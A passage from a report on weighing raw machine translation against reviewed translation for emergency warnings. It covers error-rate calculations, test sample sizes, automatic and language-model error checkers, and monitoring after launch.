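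The professional translations also took far too long for a flood warning. Hospitals can sometimes get one within 90 to 120 minutes, but several days is more common. For an urgent warning, the realistic alternatives to machine translation are often a late translation or none.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a correct warning that arrives in time is worth 1 to the reader, a critical error costs 2, and a warning that arrives too late is worth 0. Raw output contains a critical error in 2% of messages, and reviewed text in 0.2%. The average value per reader is:

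*Raw output: 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 2 = 0.94*

*Reviewed text, on time: 0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 2 = 0.994*

Review adds 0.054, but only for readers whom the warning still reaches in time. If the delay makes it useless to a share *d* of readers, the two options are equal when:

*0.994 × (1 − d) = 0.94, so d ≈ 5.4%*

Review is therefore the better choice if it comes too late for fewer than about 5.4% of readers. In a town where 10,000 people rely on the translation, that is about 540 people.

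The same method gives a limit for publishing raw output when there is no other translation. If people without a translation learn nothing, their score is 0, and publishing raw output is better as long as fewer than a third of messages contain a critical error. That limit is far too high, because some people would ask a neighbour or notice others leaving. If half of them would find out what to do anyway, the untranslated warning scores 0.5, and the limit falls to about 17%. If a critical error also scores −10 instead of −2, the limit falls to 4.5%.

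How much weight to give an error is a moral judgement as well as a practical one. Someone who drowns after reading the mistranslation "Cross the bridge" was following an official instruction, unlike someone who drowns because they could not read the warning. An agency may reasonably consider the first death worse because its own message caused it, and can give mistranslations more weight for that reason. It should publish the weight it chose, since the result depends heavily on it.

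### Tornado warnings and preparedness leaflets

The next table uses the same error rates but changes the harm an error causes and the share of readers for whom review comes too late. These numbers are also invented.

| Message | Cost of a critical error | Too late for | Raw output | Reviewed text | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado warning, translator on duty | 10 | 10% | 0.78 | 0.88 | Review |
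| Tornado warning, translator has to be found | 10 | 40% | 0.78 | 0.59 | Raw output |
| Preparedness leaflet | 2 | 0.5% | 0.94 | 0.99 | Review |

The leaflet is the easy case because delaying it until next week would harm almost nobody. It is also long, so there are more sentences the software could mistranslate.

Whether to review the translation of the tornado warning before sending it depends on staffing. Review is worth more when a wrong instruction is likely to kill, so a hazard's speed alone doesn't justify sending raw output. With errors weighted at 10, an agency should accept the delay unless it makes the warning useless to more than about 20% of readers. Canada's two-minute service might stay within that limit, but a forecaster phoning around for a Vietnamese speaker at midnight would not.

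Correcting the raw output soon after release would raise its score, though some readers may never see the correction.

### When an average hides one language

A low average error rate can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose a city sends many warnings to 9,500 Spanish readers and 500 Somali readers, and critical errors affect 0.5% of the Spanish messages and 20% of the Somali ones. The average rate across all readers would be about 1.5%, so the city would meet a 2% limit. Yet about two-thirds of the misled readers would be Somali speakers, who make up only 5% of the audience.

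The objection is right about averages across languages, but an agency can still use the method if it does the calculation separately for each language and hazard, comparing each group's translation with what that group would otherwise get. In this example, the Spanish translation would pass but the Somali one would fail, so the city should switch to a translator-approved template or a recorded message for Somali.

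A separate error limit for each language could still do harm if an agency responded to a failure by publishing nothing in that language, so each limit should come with a prepared alternative. Holding back the Spanish warning until the Somali one is ready would leave Spanish readers worse off without helping Somali readers, even though it would look fairer.

### How many messages a test needs

An error rate means little without a unit. If 0.5% of sentences contain a critical error, and errors occur independently, the share of 20-sentence messages with at least one is:

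*1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%*

For the four sentences of the Lower Ashby warning, it is about 2%. A supplier could truthfully advertise 99.5% accuracy for either.

Testing for a low rate takes a surprising number of messages. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent messages are all free of critical errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately:

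*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

Finding no errors in 300 translated messages is good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, but not that it is below 0.1%. The table gives the approximate number of error-free messages needed to support several error-rate limits.

| Maximum rate of critical errors | Messages needed if none has an error | Messages needed if one has an error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 240 |
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
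| 0.2% | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |

These totals apply separately to each combination of language and hazard. An agency that wanted to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for five languages and six hazards would need about 90,000 translated messages. Reading them at two minutes each would take 3,000 hours.

Small tests can look much more reassuring than they are. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, translators found no potentially harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's translations of four documents into three languages. Even if the 12 translations were independent tests, the true share with such errors could be as high as 22%.

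Reviewers' mistakes weaken the evidence further, because a message counts as clean if they miss its errors. If reviewers catch a share *s* of critical errors, the upper limit becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × *s*). With reviewers who catch 65%, an agency would need about 4,600 apparently clean messages, not 3,000, to support a limit of 0.1%. A second reviewer helps, but less than if the two missed errors independently, because people tend to overlook the same things. For example, most of the Spanish students who corrected the earthquake guide missed the same word for a doorway.

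Canada's weather service issues about 39,300 alerts and bulletins a year, so it could collect 3,000 messages in a month, though not 3,000 for each hazard. An American county might not issue that many in decades. Counties that use the same software could pool their results, or they could accept a looser limit, such as 1%, and disclose it.

A limit of 0.1% would not eliminate errors either. At Canada's volume, it would still allow about 39 messages with critical errors a year.

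### One wrong term repeated everywhere

The 3 ÷ *n* rule assumes that each message is an independent test, but warnings reuse the same wording, so the software may repeat the same error or the same correct translation. If it translates "watch" as *reloj* (a timepiece), for example, it may get every flood watch wrong. Reading the same correct sentence in 3,000 flood watches reveals almost nothing about how the software would translate a warning of a dam failure.

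Google Translate made errors of this kind in the Arabic posts that Saadany and colleagues studied. It consistently translated a Gulf Arabic verb meaning "want" as "father". The hospital study suggests that human errors cluster too. Professionals and the software each made serious errors in ten Spanish sections, but the professionals' errors fell in four documents and the software's in eight. Long documents may explain part of this clustering, since they have more sections.

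A standard correction estimates how many independent messages a clustered sample is worth:

*effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)*

Here *m* is the number of messages in each cluster, and *r* measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated messages to 1 for messages that are always right or wrong together. If the 3,000 messages come from 100 storms with 30 messages each, and *r* is 0.5, they provide only as much information as about 194 independent messages, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%.

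Repetition also helps testing, because if the software always translates a term the same way, one check covers thousands of future messages. The agency should therefore count how many different terms, instructions and sentence patterns its test includes, not just how many messages. Covering them is easiest with a phrase catalogue, because translators can check every option. With free text, the greatest risk comes from wording that the test never included.

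### Automatic detection of critical errors

Software that reliably detected critical errors would reduce the need for large tests and human review. Current systems find many severe errors, sometimes more than human experts do, but they miss a substantial share. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had language models mark the errors in 600 English–Russian translations and compared the results with annotations by professional linguists. They counted an error as severe if the linguists rated it 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

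*Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) tested models on the simpler task of deciding whether a German translation contained a critical error, such as a lost "not", a wrong number or a new safety risk. The paper does not give miss rates, but its scores for one set of 1,000 sentences, 300 of them with critical errors, are detailed enough to estimate them.

| Checker | Test | Severe errors missed | Severe-error flags that were wrong |
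|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with a widely used prompt | English–Russian | 55% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 with the best single prompt | English–Russian | 25% | 37% |
| Three models combined | English–Russian | 18% | 29% |
| Professional linguist | English–Russian | 35% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained for the task | English–German | about 35% | about 35% |

Popov and colleagues had no perfect answer key for calculating the linguist's miss rate. They measured one expert against two others, so a "missed" error may be one that the experts disagreed about. The three-model system matched the experts' annotations better than another expert did, at about a twentieth of the cost. This is strong evidence that software can help reviewers, but weaker evidence about how well it finds dangerous errors, because a severe mistake in a news article doesn't necessarily endanger anyone.

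Both GPT-5.4 rows use the same model, but better instructions and examples in the prompt cut the share of missed errors by more than half. Some of the prompts that Chopra and colleagues tested included an instruction to choose "no critical error" whenever the model was uncertain. That avoids false alarms, but an agency checking evacuation orders would want the model to flag a critical error when it is uncertain.

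Results also depend heavily on the test. The same GPT-4o-mini checker had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, of 0.65 out of 1 for finding critical errors in the set used for the table, but 0.94 on a set that included errors the researchers had planted. Planted errors seem easier to find than those that translation systems make, so an agency should not choose a checker based on planted errors alone.

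Other studies from 2026 are less encouraging. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) reports that the best automatic systems in a 2025 competition scored only 9% to 13% at marking the exact characters of each error, compared with 47% for people. That scoring is much stricter than Popov's and includes minor errors. For omissions, which are among the most dangerous errors in a warning, two human annotators agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.36, while four language models scored between 0.06 and 0.30 against the humans. These four models were cheaper or older than the best available, and two ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

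Medical texts produced similar problems. In *Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists checked DeepL's English translations of 30 German X-ray and scan reports. The researchers tested whether software could pick out the translations that needed review. They scored each method by how often it ranked a translation that needed review as worse than one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. No method did significantly better than guessing when one radiologist's poor rating was enough to require review. When review required poor ratings from at least two radiologists, two language models scored 0.77 and 0.79. Only eight reports met that condition, so these scores are very uncertain.

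Checkers can also be good at catching one kind of error and bad at catching another. The language model in *TermJudge* (2026), a tool for judging specialist terms, caught 215 of 227 translations with missing, added or unintelligible content. But it accepted 40 of 65 invented terms, which were word-for-word translations that specialists do not use. A checker with that weakness could approve a literal translation of "storm surge" that coastal residents would not recognise.

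### Helping staff who cannot read the translation

*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) tests a way to check translations using questions. A language model generates questions about the English text, then answers them once from the original and once from a back-translation. For the Lower Ashby warning, one question might be when the water will reach Mill Road. If one answer is 9:15 and the other is 9:50, the translation probably contains an error.

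In a simulation with medical texts, decisions to accept or reject a translation based on this method matched professional ratings 76% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% for other automatic methods. The questions were less effective at detecting changes in intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small", and they would also miss any error that back-translation hides.

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), by the same researchers, tested whether such help improves people's decisions. In the study, 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish judged whether Covid-19 advice in Spanish was safe to share. They were right 77% of the time with a table of questions and answers, 72% with a back-translation, 69% with a language model's explanation and 65% with highlighted errors. In most groups, participants were better at approving good translations than at stopping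 bad ones. A duty officer who reads no Spanish could use the question table to spot some problems, but should not be the only person approving an evacuation order.

### Using a checker to decide what people review

A checker that misses a third of critical errors can still be useful if the messages it flags go to a translator and the rest go out immediately. Suppose an agency translates 1,000 warnings, of which 20 contain a critical error. The English–German checker in the table would catch about 13 of them. It also wrongly flagged about 15% of good translations, which here means 147 false alarms. A translator would check 160 messages to find 13 errors. The other 840 would go out at once, including seven with critical errors.

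In the tornado example where a translator has to be found, this arrangement would score about 0.85, compared with 0.78 for raw output and 0.59 for review of every message. Selective review does better because most readers get their warning immediately, while the translator works on the messages most likely to be wrong.

More sensitive checkers can create too much work. In *MAATS*, Wang, Hu and Ali (2025) assigned separate language models to check accuracy, style, terminology and other aspects of a translation. Judged against human annotations, the group missed fewer than half as many accuracy errors as a single model but raised more false alarms. Across all languages, the group flagged 41,547 issues, compared with 9,217 for the single model. A translator with two minutes needs to see only the problems that could change what a reader does.

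Speed is less of an obstacle. In *How Small Can You Go?*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2025) used a small model on a laptop to check a sentence in 0.4 seconds. The smallest models often missed wrong names and numbers, which an ordinary program can check more reliably.

These studies mostly used languages with plenty of digital text, and none used emergency warnings. Almaghout and colleagues found that human annotators agree less in low-resource languages and that language models have trouble detecting when a translation is in the wrong language or variety. Until someone tests a checker in Somali, an agency should assume that it will miss more errors in Somali than in German.

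### Choosing the test messages

An agency's test should begin with the messages where an error would do the most damage. A random sample of last year's warnings would contain many about thunderstorms and perhaps none about chemical leaks. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of ancient Greek medical writing, found that critical errors clustered around rare technical terms, even in otherwise adequate translations. It suggests using word frequency to find risky passages with little effort. A weather service could list the words that rarely appear in its archive and write test messages that use them.

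The agency should then report the results for these messages separately. If they were combined with routine warnings, the overall error rate would depend on how many difficult messages the testers happened to include.

The English test messages should be as untidy as real ones. Martos and colleagues used instructions that doctors had issued, because standardised texts are easier to read and translate. A test of warnings should therefore keep the typing errors, local road names and hurried sentences that forecasters produce during a storm. It should also use messages that the supplier has not seen.

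### Checks on numbers, places and negations

Before a person reads the translation, a simple program can extract every time, distance, road name and telephone number from the English and check that each appears in the translation. It needs rules for legitimate changes, such as 9:15 pm becoming 21:15. These checks would have caught Canada's replacement of Rainy River with Saguenay, and they can keep running after launch because they take almost no time.

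Negations are harder, because languages express them in different ways. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that language models preserve negation accurately, though slightly less well than they preserve positive statements. The study relied on another language model to check each sentence. An agency should still test every "do not" in its standard instructions in every language, since there are few of them and reversing one could kill someone.

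### Grading errors by what the reader would do

Almaghout and colleagues explain that the most common professional scoring method counts a major error as 5 points, a minor one as 1 and a punctuation error as 0.1. Under that system, five clumsy phrases count as much as one major error such as "Cross the bridge". Warnings need a scale based on consequences, and the hospital scale is a good model. The last column of this table adapts it to Lower Ashby.

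| Grade | Hospital scale | Possible equivalent in the flood warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harms the patient | "Cross the bridge" |
| 2 | Impairs care | "On foot" is missing |
| 3 | Delays care | The arrival time is unreadable |
| 4 | Unclear effect | "Higher ground" becomes "a high place" |
| 5 | No effect | A missing full stop |

Grades 1 and 2 would count as critical here. Grade 3 would too if the delay could trap someone, which is likely when the water is fifteen minutes away. An agency should decide which grades count as critical before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to downgrade the errors it finds.

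People apply scales like this inconsistently. In the radiology study, the eight readers' overall quality scores agreed barely more than they would by chance, but the readers largely agreed on the wording they corrected. Seibold and colleagues conclude that corrections are a more dependable guide than scores. Testers could therefore ask each bilingual reviewer to correct the warning first and then write down what a reader of the uncorrected version might do.

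Translators can't always judge how dangerous an error is. In the hospital study, they could mark an error's effect as uncertain, and two paediatricians then graded it. A forecaster or fire officer could do this for warnings. The test should also include human translations, without telling the graders which are which, so that the software's error rate can be compared with that of human translators.

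### Reader tests and a trial without publication

Even a careful expert can only predict how readers will respond, so the agency also needs to ask people who depend on the language what they would do after reading the translation. As in the earlier reader experiments, a few dozen participants are enough to find a badly chosen verb. A second group should read the English for comparison.

Using several methods together helps because each misses different problems. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) combined five, including back-translation, comparison with professional translations and agreement between different models. None of the five involved asking patients what they would do, so even an elaborate set of text comparisons can fail to test how readers would act on a translation.

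The agency can then run the software on live warnings for a season without publishing the translations. This shows how the software performs during real storms, when many messages arrive at once and forecasters are tired. The trial also reveals blank outputs, blocked sentences and lost connections, and lets the agency measure how long review takes. In the worked example, the choice between raw and reviewed text depends on that delay, which most agencies would otherwise have to guess.

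If the trial reveals a critical error, the agency should fix the cause and test again with new messages. Passing a retest on only the messages that exposed the problem would show just that the software now translates those messages correctly.

### After the system goes live

The agency should keep using the software version it tested, but some suppliers make the version hard to identify. Seibold and colleagues could record only when and how they accessed DeepL, because the company does not disclose a fixed version for each request. If the contract cannot guarantee a fixed version, the agency can retranslate the same few hundred sentences every night and have someone read any translation that changes. After an update, it should repeat the tests on severe messages before using the new version.

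The system also needs approved fallback text for when a number is missing, when the checker flags a message and no translator is available, or when the software fails to respond. For Lower Ashby, this text might be only "Flash flood. Climb to higher ground now, on foot." Readers would not get the arrival time or the warning about the bridge, but they would have a correct instruction.

Most errors in translations that read fluently will not show up in readers' complaints, so the agency should have translators check a random sample of published messages. Finding no critical errors in 300 sampled messages a year in one language would support a claim that fewer than 1% contain such errors, as long as the messages are varied enough to count as independent. Publishing the result for each language would let a community judge how far to rely on the translations.

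Readers, radio presenters and emergency workers also need a quick way to report a mistake to someone who can withdraw the message. The correction should go to the same people through the same channel and start with the right instruction. In Lower Ashby, it would start with "Do not cross the bridge", followed by a sentence saying that the earlier message was wrong. The agency can then add the mistranslated sentence to its test set, so that every later version of the software has to translate it correctly.
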